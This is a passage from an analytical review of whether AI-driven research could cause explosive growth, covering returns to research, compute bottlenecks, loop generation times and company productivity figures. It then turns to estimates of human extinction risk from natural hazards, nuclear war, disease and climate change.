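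Researchers disagree about whether efficiency belongs in the model. Tadepalli describes a 2026 paper by Cunningham and Shetty that compares AI research to picking apples, where AI can reach apples up to a certain height. Their model treats AI labour as abundant, so only the height matters. If they are right, the less certain half of Tadepalli's condition no longer applies. However, a company with a fixed number of computers can't have unlimited AI labour.

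### Weaknesses the estimates share

All of these estimates depend on counting research effort correctly. Erdil and colleagues give the example of chess programs, where you could count only the people working on the best programs or everyone in the world who works on game-playing software. In a young field the smaller group usually grows faster, because it starts from almost nothing, so counting only that group makes *r* look lower.

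Suppose algorithms improve threefold a year, which is about 1.6 doublings. If research effort doubles every year, *r* is 1.6 and progress accelerates once AI takes over the research, but if effort doubles every six months, *r* is 0.8 and progress slows. AI companies have hired so quickly that either growth rate could be defensible, depending on whom you count.

Computing is a more serious omission. Researchers test their ideas by running experiments, and the computing available for this has grown along with the number of researchers. An estimate that counts only people therefore overstates their contribution. If people and computers contributed equally and computing grew at least as fast as the workforce, an estimated *r* of 1.2 should be 0.6 or less for a loop in which the stock of computers stays fixed. This could reverse Eth and Davidson's conclusion, and it makes me doubt that *r* is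 safely above 1.

There is also an error in the other direction, because the equation counts an efficiency gain only as extra copies, while companies can use the same gain to train a cleverer system. If one clever system is worth more than many ordinary ones, the feedback is stronger than the equation implies.

Historical data can't settle much of this. Erdil and colleagues reanalysed Bloom and colleagues' figures for the American economy and found that productivity and research effort both rose so steadily that their correlation was 0.974. The 67 years of data were about as useful as three independent years for telling λ and β apart. They could not even rule out λ = 0, which would mean that hiring more researchers had no effect on productivity.

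Hardly anyone believes that research has no effect, but the result weakens the claim that Bloom and colleagues precisely measured how fast ideas get harder to find, at least for the whole economy. It should concern people who expect an explosion just as much, because they apply the same equation to software with far less data.

Even a correct estimate of past returns might not hold for long. Software can't become infinitely efficient, so *r* should fall as software approaches the best possible design. An explosion that began would therefore stop at some point, and nobody knows how much more efficient software would become before it did.

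### From AI research to the whole economy

Erdil and Besiroglu explain why the economy as a whole could still see runaway growth even though the American economy's *r* is only about 0.3. An economy can use its output to build more machines as well as to pay for research, and if AI can do people's work, more machines also means more workers.

Write output as *Y* = *AK*ᵅ, where *K* is all the machines, including those that do the work of people, and α is the share by which output responds to them. If the economy doubles both its machines and its research effort, *A* eventually rises by a factor of 2ʳ and output by a factor of

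$$2^{\,r+\alpha}$$

Output more than doubles whenever *r* + α is above 1, so each round of investment funds a larger one. If twice as many machines can produce twice as much, α is 1, and with *r* = 0.32 output rises 2.5-fold. At that value of *r*, growth accelerates as long as α is above 0.68, so ideas can get much harder to find without stopping the acceleration.

They also have an argument that needs no new ideas. Suppose that technology stands still and the economy simply builds AI workers. By their calculation, output would grow by more than 30% a year if an AI worker costs less to build than

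$$\$150{,}000\times s^{10/7}$$

where *s* is the share of output that the economy saves and invests. They took the brain to do 10¹⁵ operations a second, between Moravec's figure and Kurzweil's. At the chip prices of the time, a machine that fast cost about $15,000 to buy. A saving rate of 20% would be enough, and many countries save more.

This argument is much more sensitive to the brain's computing power than Kurzweil's dates were. With his figure of 10¹⁶, an AI worker would cost $150,000, and the argument would work only if the economy saved everything it produced. Cheaper chips would eventually solve this problem, since prices fall tenfold in seven or eight years at the rate Epoch reports. But the argument also assumes software as efficient as the brain, which is a large part of what needs explaining.

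Erdil and Besiroglu call growth explosive when world output is at least 30% above its level in any earlier year, so recovery from a disaster doesn't count. At 30% a year, the economy doubles about every two years and eight months. That would be transformative, but it falls well short of Kurzweil's singularity.

They considered nine objections and thought none of them decisive:

- Governments might restrict AI. Erdil and Besiroglu take this seriously, but stopping explosive growth would usually require lasting agreement around the world, while the cost of training AI keeps falling and the rewards for breaking ranks grow.
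- Land, energy and other things that people can't quickly produce more of might run short. They agree that these would limit growth at some point, but complain that critics seldom calculate where.
- People might prefer goods and services from other people. They think this objection often underestimates what AI could do if it really could take over most kinds of work.

They put the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100 at about even. They warn against confidence in that number because it comes from applying economic models far beyond the conditions in which anyone has tested them. An earlier review by Davidson (2021) gave 30%, assuming sufficiently advanced AI arrives.

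I think their reply on land and energy is weaker than the others. Leaving a limit out of a model doesn't show that the limit is far away, even if critics can't say where it is and so haven't shown that it is close.

### The case for slow growth

The economist William Nordhaus tested for an approaching singularity in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021). He mainly asked how easily computing can replace workers and other equipment. If it replaces them easily, businesses buy so many more computers as prices fall that computing takes a growing share of spending, and eventually the whole economy grows about as fast as computing does. If every extra computer still needs somebody to use it, computing's share shrinks as its price falls, and the economy can grow only as fast as its slowest essential part.

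Nordhaus looked for signs of the first pattern in economic statistics, such as accelerating productivity and a rising share of income going to the owners of capital, and concluded that a singularity was not near. This is good evidence that fifty years of cheaper computers had not started one, and it counts against predicting a singularity directly from Kurzweil's price charts. It is much weaker evidence about AI systems that can do research, because his data come from a time when computers needed people to tell them what to do.

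The economist Robert Gordon goes further and expects growth to fade. *Draft for comment*, an essay on the Progress Forum, quotes him on "the death of innovation, the end of growth". He argues that the great inventions of the century after 1870, such as electric power, running water and the car engine, changed ordinary life in ways that could happen only once. He says computers raised productivity growth for only about a decade. The economist Tyler Cowen also thinks the easy discoveries are gone, but considers the slowdown temporary.

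According to the essay, growth can continue even as ideas get harder to find, because in Jones's model it only requires that research effort keep growing. But effort can't grow by 5% a year forever if only people do research, since the population is growing far more slowly and may soon start to shrink. With a fixed number of researchers and an *r* of 0.32, each doubling of productivity would take nearly nine times as long as the last. If one took 50 years, the next would take more than 400.

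The same equation can therefore produce Gordon's slowdown or Good's explosion. If AI never replaces human researchers and the number of researchers stays fixed, growth slows as ideas get harder to find, which is something like the future Gordon describes.

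## Delays, bottlenecks and the measured pace of AI research by AI

Even if the returns to research, *r*, are above 1, an explosion might not follow. The equation behind *r* assumes that more AI researchers always bring faster progress. But those researchers also need computers to test their ideas, have to wait while new models train, and depend on people for work that AI still does badly.

### Can thinking replace experiments?

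Adding AI researchers doesn't let a company with a fixed stock of computers run more large experiments. Good researchers can partly make up for this by choosing experiments more carefully and learning more from small ones. Sceptics reply that a promising idea eventually needs a test on a large model, however much thought has gone into it.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far thinking can replace experiments. In their model, research effort *F* depends on labour *L* and on computing for experiments *K*:

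$$F=\left[\gamma K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}+(1-\gamma)L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right]^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

Here γ is the weight of computing, and σ (sigma) measures how easily labour and computing can replace each other. The table shows how much research effort rises when labour grows and computing doesn't, if both start with equal weight.

| Growth in research labour | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2.58 |
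|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times | 4.6 times |
| 100 times | 2 times | 10 times | 35 times |
| 1,000 times | 2 times | 32 times | 330 times |

When σ is 0.5, no number of AI researchers can do more than double the research effort. The condition for an explosion therefore changes with σ:

- If σ is above 1, *r* has to be above 1, as before.
- If σ is exactly 1, *r* times the weight of labour has to be above 1. With equal weights, *r* must be above 2.
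- If σ is below 1, no value of *r* is enough. Ideas would have to get easier to find, and in that case a fixed number of human researchers could cause an explosion without any help from AI. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible.

They estimated σ at 2.58 from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over those years, and the companies bought so much more of it that wages fell as a share of research spending. This happens when companies can replace labour with computing.

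Whitfill and Wu then counted experiments instead of raw computing. As the best models grow, an experiment at a realistic scale needs more computing, so they divided each company's research computing by the computing it used for training. Measured this way, experiments became more expensive relative to researchers, because models grew faster than computing prices fell. The companies still spent a growing share of their money on experiments, which suggests that they couldn't do without them. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

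The same spending records support an intelligence explosion or rule it out, depending on whether researchers need a certain amount of computing or a certain number of large experiments. The second assumption seems more realistic, because accounting for the size of training runs reversed the result, which should not have happened if raw computing were the right measure.

But the data for counting experiments are worse. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, one for each company in each year, and no yearly figures for research computing. They assumed that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training, and they warn that this could make the lower estimate badly wrong. The assumption keeps the number of large experiments a company could run constant, so the calculation shows only whether companies employed fewer people when wages rose relative to computing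 prices, at a given scale of training. They didn't, but they might have kept hiring because they were competing for scarce talent.

The assumed ratio was probably far off as well. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Epoch estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its research and development computing in 2024 for the final training of models, and 90% for experiments. If the error was the same every year, it wouldn't affect σ, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it was.

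### Improvements that need bigger computers

Some better algorithms save computing only on very large models. Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained older kinds of language model with and without particular innovations to find the sources of efficiency gains. Tadepalli reports that the team accounted for a 6,930-fold improvement in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefits depend on scale contributed a factor of about 2,700, and the rest contributed a factor of only 2.6, or about 9% a year.

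This matters because a software intelligence explosion has to happen on a fixed stock of computers. Tadepalli gets his figure of 1.07 for the returns to efficiency by comparing growth in efficiency, which he takes to be about 2.5-fold a year, with growth in research staff, which was about 2.4-fold. If only the 9% counted, the returns would be about 0.1, far too low for an explosion.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest a reason not to go that far. Researchers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they knew bigger computers were coming. If computing power stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for improvements that work at the existing scale. We can't tell from history how many they would find, because AI companies have never had to look under those conditions.

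Data could hold AI back in a similar way. Cunningham and colleagues cite the AI researcher Beren Millidge's argument that most of what people call algorithmic progress comes from better data. Filtering bad text out of the training data gives only a one-time gain. Practice problems for reinforcement learning are easier to produce in large numbers, and AI systems could help design them, so this bottleneck might ease as AI improves.

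### Work that AI can't do yet

Tadepalli's model also depends on capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do. In his simulations, 49% of runs ended in an explosion, but he warns that this figure isn't the probability of one, because he chose the input ranges to cover the published estimates, which are poor.

To measure capability, Tadepalli assumed that AI can do every research task shorter than its time horizon and none that are longer. Judging by the lengths of METR's tasks, each doubling of the horizon then lets AI take over about 60% of the work that still needed people, so five doublings would leave people with about 1% of the work they started with. After allowing for the part of the trend that came from bigger computers, he estimated capability returns at 3.45.

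The assumption is optimistic about AI's abilities. An expert may need only ten minutes to choose a research question, but AI could still be bad at this even when it can do a week of software work. METR, for example, found that its staff could use none of the tests that AI models designed. The figure of 3.45 is also higher than the median across Tadepalli's simulations, which was 2.01.

The model leaves out computing for experiments and training, and including it would make an explosion less likely. Cunningham and colleagues cite a figure of about 3.3-fold annual growth in the world's AI chips. If computing that grew at this rate supplied half of all research effort and people supplied the other half, efficiency returns would fall from 1.07 to about 0.9.

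Other omissions make an explosion look less likely than it is. If an AI chose research projects better than any person could, it would count in the model only as a more efficient worker at that task. AI also never takes over research completely in the model, though some forecasters expect this to happen within a few years.

Cunningham and colleagues describe how AI could also cause a burst of progress that soon ends. Suppose training a model consists of two processes that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process practically free cuts the total cost by about half, and further work on it saves almost nothing. Some improvements also have a limit. A program that already runs at half of a chip's maximum speed can become at most twice as fast on that chip.

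They expect AI to help most with work that a computer can check easily, such as making models run faster, and less with inventing new model designs. Progress might therefore accelerate only in some areas, with AI improving rapidly at programming, mathematics and refining its own algorithms, but at the usual pace at everything else.

### How long each loop takes

Ord starts from the fact that AI systems improve in steps. Somebody has to design, train and switch on a new system before it can help with the next one. He calls the time this takes the generation time, a term borrowed from the study of populations and epidemics. The table shows how long different numbers of these loops take if the first takes six months.

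| Loops completed | Every loop takes 6 months | Each loop takes half as long as the last | Loop number *n* takes 6/*n* months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 2 | 12 months | 9 months | 9 months |
| 4 | 2 years | 11.25 months | 12.5 months |
| 10 | 5 years | 11.99 months | 17.6 months |
| 100 | 50 years | just under 12 months | 31 months |
| 1 million | 500,000 years | just under 12 months | 86 months |

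Six-month loops allow only 20 improvements in ten years. Each can bring a larger gain than the last, so growth can be super-exponential, but 20 finite gains can't add up to infinity. If loops start at six months and keep halving in length, infinitely many fit into one year. Capability could then reach infinity even if each loop added only one point to some score. Generation time must approach zero fast enough for the total time to stay finite, and 6/*n*, in the last column, is slightly too slow.

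The halving loop is also an absurd description of real research, because by the 25th loop a system would have to design, train and test its successor in less than a second.

Real loops range in length from seconds to decades. Ord estimates that replacing the machines that print today's most advanced chips takes decades and improving the main training run takes months. An AI system can rewrite the software tools around it in seconds. But tools are only a small part of what makes a system good at research, so he expects these short loops to run out of improvements quickly unless the model itself gets better.

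He thinks it very unlikely that generation times can come arbitrarily close to zero, and describes a plausible course for an explosion that reaches this limit:

1. AI takes over more of the research and the loops get shorter, so growth speeds up.
2. The loops reach their minimum length. If each one still improves AI by the same percentage, growth continues as an exponential, but a much faster one than people achieved.
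3. AI approaches some ceiling and progress levels off.

If each loop in the middle phase doubled AI's efficiency and took two weeks, the shortest time possible, efficiency would grow 67-million-fold in a year. The time each loop takes is therefore a strong objection to literally infinite growth but a weak one to a technological singularity, which requires only that change happen faster than human affairs can keep up with. The objection would be stronger if the shortest useful loop took several months.

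Ord leaves open where growth would stop. It might continue to the best that any intelligence can do, or it could stop much lower, at the limits of silicon chips, neural networks or the available data.

He also warns against reading too much into a short run of accelerating growth. Rises of 10%, 20% and 30% in successive months would fit a curve that never reaches infinity. He suggests governments could require AI companies to report their generation times.

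### What the companies have measured

Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to publish figures on how much AI contributes to their own research. For its index of research led by its Claude models, Anthropic divided its model development into 378 task categories, weighted each by the staff time it takes, and used its own models to rate how far Claude has taken it over. Anthropic published only the totals. The table lists the index alongside other measures that Cunningham and colleagues collected.

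| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's AI research that Claude leads, under human supervision | under 1% (February 2026) | 26% (August 2026) |
| Code each Anthropic engineer adds per day | 1 (2024) | about 8 (spring 2026) |
| How often Claude beat human researchers at research decisions | 50% (models from 2025) | 64% (April 2026) |
| Share of OpenAI's research computing used to run AI for coding | 1 (January 2026) | about 100 (July 2026) |

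Where the table gives a starting value of 1, the later value is a multiple of it.

These figures, like the rising success of OpenAI's agents at its research tasks, show that AI does much more of the work than it did a year or two ago, but they don't measure how much faster research is going. Engineers who add eight times as much code may be adding code that matters less, and the hundredfold rise at OpenAI reflects the company's spending rather than its discoveries. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human review of code has become the bottleneck at Anthropic, the kind of problem Thorstad described.

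In a survey for the April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, a model far ahead of Anthropic's earlier ones, the company's staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. People are poor judges of their own gains. In an earlier METR experiment, experienced programmers thought AI tools had sped them up, but the tools had slowed them down.

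Anthropic didn't think its research was going four times as fast. It estimated that doubling the overall pace of progress would take a productivity gain about ten times as large as the one it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes that estimate. Redwood guesses that progress would double if staff could do everything about five times as fast, whereas Anthropic's figure implies they would need to work about 40 times as fast.

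Anthropic and Redwood disagree about how much research depends on labour. If the pace of progress is proportional to labour speed raised to a fixed power, Anthropic's estimate implies a power of about 0.19 and Redwood's about 0.43. If the fourfold gain in labour speed were real, it would have sped up progress by about 30% on Anthropic's estimate and about 80% on Redwood's, less than a doubling in either case.

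Test-score estimates of how much AI progress has sped up depend heavily on when you think the acceleration began. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* describes Anthropic's own analysis of its models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Progress became 1.86 times as fast if the trend changed with Claude Opus 4.5, or 4.28 times as fast if it changed with Opus 4.6, a few months later. The higher figure depends almost entirely on Mythos Preview, which came two months after Opus 4.6. One unusually good model can produce a jump like that even if research hasn't permanently sped up. METR's later figure for Anthropic, 1.9 times since October 2025, is close to the lower estimate.

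### Is the loop self-sustaining?

Cunningham and colleagues avoid the term "recursive self-improvement" because people define it in so many ways. They ask instead whether AI progress is accelerating in a self-sustaining way, meaning that it would keep speeding up even if the number of researchers and the amount of computing stayed fixed.

Their condition multiplies three quantities:

$$\text{returns to research}\times\text{gain in research effort per point}\times\text{points gained from efficiency} > 1$$

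The points are those of Epoch's index. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that algorithms have improved about threefold a year and research effort has also grown about threefold, so the returns to research are about 1. Doubling the efficiency of algorithms adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points have to make research effort double as well, so that the next doubling of efficiency comes at least as quickly. Each point must therefore raise research effort by about 15%. (They calculate with logarithms. With ordinary compounding, the figure is nearer 17%.)

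One test of the threshold compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 16 points higher. When the older model came out, studies had found no clear benefit to engineers from using AI. If Anthropic's staff became four times as productive over those 16 points, each point raised productivity by about 9%. To pass the threshold, the staff would have had to become about twelve times as productive.

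Cunningham and colleagues think even 9% is probably too high, because the fourfold gain is self-reported and labour is only part of research. They cite an estimate that researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If labour's share of research effort is also a third, a fourfold gain in labour productivity raises the total only about 1.6-fold, or about 3% a point.

Other reasonable inputs give the opposite answer. The paper also lists an estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year. With that figure and everything else unchanged, the returns to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to between 7% and 8%, so the 9% would be enough. The 9% is also an average over 16 points, so the recent gain per point could be higher. If the whole fourfold gain from AI came during the last eight points, each of those would have been worth about 19%, which is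 above the original threshold.

The result is therefore a useful check on claims that a runaway loop is obviously under way, but not strong evidence that one is far off. Two of the paper's authors make a similar point in a note published by METR (2026), where they call the calculation "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

The calculation leaves out money. Better AI earns more, which pays for more chips and data, and these improve AI further. AI companies' revenue has been growing about threefold a year, although investors pay for much of their spending. This loop could sustain an acceleration that software alone couldn't, but it would be slower because people have to build factories, power stations and data centres. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition in the United States led to the cancellation of at least 20 data-centre projects in the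 first three months of 2026.

### Has the singularity begun?

Several technology executives say that an AI takeoff has begun. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in a 2025 essay, *The Gentle Singularity*, that "the takeoff has started". He meant a gradual process in which AI tools help researchers build better AI, and he distinguished this from an AI that rewrites itself without help.

Whether such claims are true depends mostly on what the words mean. Cunningham (2026) surveyed the vocabulary in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* and found that writers had coined most of the terms and never used them again. Even the few that became common, such as "singularity" and "recursive self-improvement", have several meanings. The table compares some of them with the evidence.

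| What has to happen | Who uses this meaning | Has it happened by late 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| AI helps to build better AI | Altman, Elon Musk, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy | Yes |
| AI progress would keep accelerating with people and computers fixed | Cunningham and colleagues | Probably not |
| AI designs and builds its successor without people | Jack Clark of Anthropic | No |
| Economic growth becomes too fast for ordinary economics to explain | the commentator James Pethokoukis | No |

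In the weakest of these senses, the claim is true but not very interesting. Engineers were using computers to design better computers decades ago, as Kurzweil pointed out, and no singularity followed. AI now does more of the work, but that alone doesn't show that the gains will build on each other.

In May 2026 Clark gave a 60% chance that, by the end of 2028, an AI system would be able to build its own successor without human help, but he did not claim that the singularity had arrived. A month later, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which he co-wrote, called this recursive self-improvement and added, "We are not there yet". According to The Decoder, Anthropic thinks it is on a path where people still decide what to work on, and a company of 100 could do the work of 10,000 or more. It treats full recursive self-improvement as a separate possibility, and thinks a third, in which progress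 stalls, is unlikely because it sees no sign of progress levelling off.

Even an AI that could build its successor alone might not bring about a singularity. If each successor took longer to build than the last, or had to wait months for its experiments, research could slow down even if it were fully automated.

Pethokoukis (2026), in *Are we just 18 months away from everything changing?*, uses "Singularity" for a period of economic growth so rapid that standard economic intuitions begin to fail. Economic data have shown no such growth. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

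## How likely extinction is from causes other than advanced AI

The chance that extinction comes before a singularity depends on the yearly risk of extinction from causes other than advanced AI. Humanity's long survival limits how high that risk can be from natural dangers. Human-made dangers are too recent for this reasoning to help much, so estimates of their risk depend mostly on judgement.

### What 200,000 years of survival implies

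Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, asked how high the risk of extinction from natural causes could be before our survival so far would be implausibly unlikely. Their method covers all natural causes together, including undiscovered ones.

If a species faces a constant extinction hazard rate of μ per year, its chance of surviving for *t* years is *e*^(−μ*t*). Fossils from Ethiopia show that anatomically modern people lived about 200,000 years ago. If μ were 1 in 10,000, the chance of lasting that long would be *e*⁻²⁰, or about 1 in 500 million, so the true rate is almost certainly lower.

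To turn this into a limit, choose the smallest chance of survival you are prepared to believe in, call it *L*, and solve for the rate:

$$\mu_{\max}=\frac{\ln(1/L)}{t}$$

If *L* is one in a million, the limit is 13.8/200,000, or about 1 in 14,000 a year. If *L* is one in ten, the limit is about 1 in 87,000 a year. A longer record gives a lower limit.

| Start of the record | Years survived | Almost certainly below | Probably below |
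|---|---|---|---|
| Modern humans (Ethiopian fossils) | 200,000 | 1 in 14,000 | 1 in 87,000 |
| Modern humans (Moroccan fossils) | 315,000 | 1 in 23,000 | 1 in 137,000 |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 43,000 | 1 in 255,000 |
| First members of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 140,000 | 1 in 870,000 |

"Probably" needs care here because *L* is the chance of surviving at a given rate, not the chance that the rate is that high. The two are equal only if you start by assuming every rate is equally plausible, in which case there is a 10% chance that the natural rate is above 1 in 87,000.

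Even if the annual risk of natural extinction were 1 in 87,000, the chance of it happening in the next hundred years would be only about 0.1%. That figure is an upper bound, and the true risk could be far lower.

### Are survivors bound to find a safe past?

Humanity's long record of survival might reflect luck instead of safety. However dangerous the world is, only people whose ancestors survived can use that record to estimate the risk of extinction.

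Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested this objection by supposing that, after humans appear, a further step such as language or science must happen before anyone can study the past. In their simplest model, the step has the same small chance of happening each year. Even if that chance is almost zero, the limits change little, from 1 in 14,000 to 1 in 12,000 and from 1 in 87,000 to 1 in 53,000.

If the world were so dangerous that humans typically died out within 1,000 years, the few groups lucky enough to develop science would mostly have done so within about 1,000 years, because hardly any would last longer. Humans have existed for 200,000 years, which would be very surprising in such a world.

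This answer fails if science always takes about 200,000 years to develop, because every scientist would then have a long past, whatever the danger. But at a hazard rate of 1 in 10,000, a species would have only the 1-in-500-million chance described above of surviving long enough to develop science. (The paper gives 1 in 200 million, which seems to be a slip.) The objection therefore explains our record only if early science was even less likely than that. The archaeological evidence suggests that the timing was flexible. Some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, while such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago.

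The team also checked the limits against events that did not affect whether anyone would be alive to study them. The highest of the usual estimates for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or about a 1 in 560,000 chance of extinction per year for each species. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years. Asteroids at least five kilometres wide hit the Earth about once every six million years.

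Very large volcanic eruptions are a partial exception, since by one estimate they happen every 17,000 years, but people have lived through them. The largest of the past two million years, at Toba in Indonesia, took place 74,000 years ago, and communities in South Africa thrived before and after it.

There is also direct evidence about asteroids. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), a review of the research, reports that astronomers have traced the paths of 95% of those more than a kilometre wide. They estimate a chance of about 1 in 120,000 that one will hit the Earth in the next century, and some people would survive most impacts of that size.

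A similar argument covers accidents in physics experiments, such as a particle collider creating something that destroys the planet. Natural collisions between cosmic rays and other matter are far more common than those physicists produce. *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* uses this to put the yearly risk from colliders below one in a trillion.

### Why the record doesn't cover modern dangers

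The limit applies only to dangers that have stayed the same or diminished. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites the risk researcher Seth Baum, who warns that the limit ignores how natural disasters might interact with the weaknesses of modern civilization. A new disease that once would have killed a few isolated bands of people can now spread by plane, and a government could mistake a small asteroid impact for a nuclear attack.

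The record is still a little useful in such cases. Given the near-certain limit on past risk, someone who thinks natural diseases now have a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing everyone each year has to explain how modern conditions made them at least 14 times as dangerous as they were.

Humanity's survival record is nearly useless for estimating the risk from nuclear weapons. Applying the same formula to the 81 years since 1945 shows only that the yearly risk is probably below 1 in 35, which is consistent with almost any estimate proposed so far.

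Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think human-made dangers are probably greater than natural ones. They cite President Kennedy's estimate that the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis were between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in 1,000 killed everyone, the risk of extinction in 1962 was at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times their near-certain upper limit on the risk from natural causes.

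That comparison uses one of the most dangerous years on record and an assumed chance that a nuclear war causes extinction. If the average chance of nuclear war were 1% a year, the same assumption would give a yearly extinction risk of 1 in 100,000, slightly below their probable upper limit for natural causes. So the comparison depends almost entirely on how likely a nuclear war is to kill everyone.

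### Nuclear war

A nuclear war could cause extinction only through a long chain of events. Countries would have to fire many weapons, the resulting fires would have to put enough soot into the upper atmosphere to block sunlight for years, harvests would have to fail almost everywhere, and everyone who survived the famine would then have to die.

Scientists disagree most about how much soot a nuclear war would produce and how widely it would spread. Xia and colleagues (2022) estimated that more than two billion people could die after a nuclear war between India and Pakistan, and more than five billion after one between Russia and the United States. Reisner and colleagues (2019) calculated that fires would produce less soot and spread it less widely, so the effects would be milder. ÓhÉigeartaigh treats the disagreement as unresolved.

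Even the worse of these estimates leaves about three billion people alive. In most scenarios some people survive, because most targets are in the Northern Hemisphere and some people live on remote islands or in the Arctic, which nobody has a reason to bomb. The number of warheads has also fallen, from more than 70,000 in the 1980s to about 12,500 in 2023. ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly, though it would leave people much less able to deal with the next threat.

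In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, estimated the chances of catastrophe and of extinction by 2100. The tournament defined catastrophe as more than a tenth of humanity dying within five years, and extinction as fewer than 5,000 people left alive.

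| Median estimate for nuclear weapons | Catastrophe by 2100 | Extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| 88 superforecasters | 4% | 0.074% |
| 13 nuclear experts | 8% | 0.55% |

The experts thought a nuclear catastrophe was twice as likely as the superforecasters did, but extinction more than seven times as likely. The groups therefore disagreed more about the effects of a nuclear war than about whether one would happen, and many participants said their views depended on whether they trusted the models of nuclear winter. Some suspected that researchers who campaign for arms control had exaggerated the effects, though one team admitted that the researchers might have started campaigning because their results frightened them.

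### Disease

The 1918 influenza pandemic killed between 1% and 5% of the world's population. By one estimate, diseases that Europeans brought to the Americas killed about 90% of the Indigenous population. To cause extinction, a disease would have to reach nearly everyone on Earth and kill or sterilize nearly everyone it reached. ÓhÉigeartaigh knows of no credible account of how a natural pandemic could do this by itself.

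A pandemic normally falls short of causing extinction because some people never catch the disease, and some who do are resistant to it. People who worry about engineered diseases think deliberate design could weaken both protections. They also fear that a pandemic could make food, water and power supplies collapse, killing people who never caught the disease.

Few people would want to kill everyone. Even the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, the usual example of a group with such aims, planned for several thousand of its members to survive. The cult carried out nerve-gas attacks in the 1990s and tried to make a weapon from anthrax. An accident would not require anyone to want extinction, and governments have run large weapons programmes in the past.

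Estimates of the risk of extinction from disease differ more than those for nuclear war. According to Williams's summary of the tournament's biology results, the superforecasters' combined estimate for natural and engineered diseases was 0.012% by 2100, while the biology experts' was 1.01%. Only seven experts answered the final survey. The organizers also kept these questions out of the main tournament, in case detailed discussion gave somebody dangerous ideas, so neither group had to defend its estimates.

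*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) uses the tournament's forecasts to estimate the chance that an engineered pandemic, if one happened, would cause human extinction. The estimate is 0.2% using the superforecasters' figures and 3.9% using the experts'. As with nuclear war, the two groups disagreed more about whether the catastrophe would cause extinction than about whether it would happen. The experts' yearly chance of such a pandemic was about seven times the superforecasters', and their chance that it would then kill everyone was about twenty times as high.

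Williams found that the two groups gave fairly similar estimates for specific events such as laboratory leaks and biological attacks, even though their overall figures differed. Either some forecasters hadn't connected these estimates with their overall figures, or the experts were thinking of some route that the questions didn't cover.

Mirror bacteria might weaken the usual protections against extinction. Many of the molecules in living things can be left-handed or right-handed, and all known life uses the same version of each main building block. In 2024 a group of leading biologists called for a halt to efforts to build a mirror bacterium, in which these molecules would be reversed. They thought it would probably escape the organisms that eat bacteria and the immune systems of people, animals and plants, and could cause lethal infections on an "unprecedented" scale.

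An organism that spread through soil and water and also attacked crops would be much harder to avoid than a disease that passes only from person to person, which might never reach an isolated island. But nobody has made a mirror bacterium, so there is no data for estimating how far one would spread or whether anyone could shelter from it. The warning is a good reason not to build one, and shows why surviving natural diseases doesn't prove that people would survive every disease they could make.

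### Climate change

Unlike the other dangers, climate change is already happening, but extinction would require far more warming than most forecasts include. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change estimates that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would probably warm the planet by 2.5 to 4 °C. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite a rough suggestion from 2009 that warming has a 1% chance of reaching 20 °C, which would make most of the planet too hot for people.

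At 4 °C per doubling, 20 °C of warming would take five doublings, or 32 times as much carbon dioxide as before the industrial revolution, which is about twenty times today's level. The calculation leaves out sudden changes that could add warming. In one model, a type of low cloud that shades the oceans breaks up when carbon dioxide reaches about three times today's level, which adds another 8 °C, though the scientists who built the model said it was very uncertain.

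Warming would usually fall short of causing extinction because it takes decades or centuries and some regions stay habitable throughout. Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill think the direct risk is very low. The climate researcher Luke Kemp and colleagues reply that scientists have hardly studied the worst cases, and that warming could make wars and other disasters more likely. Both could be right, since warming can add to other extinction risks even if it is unlikely to kill everyone directly.

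### Disasters in combination

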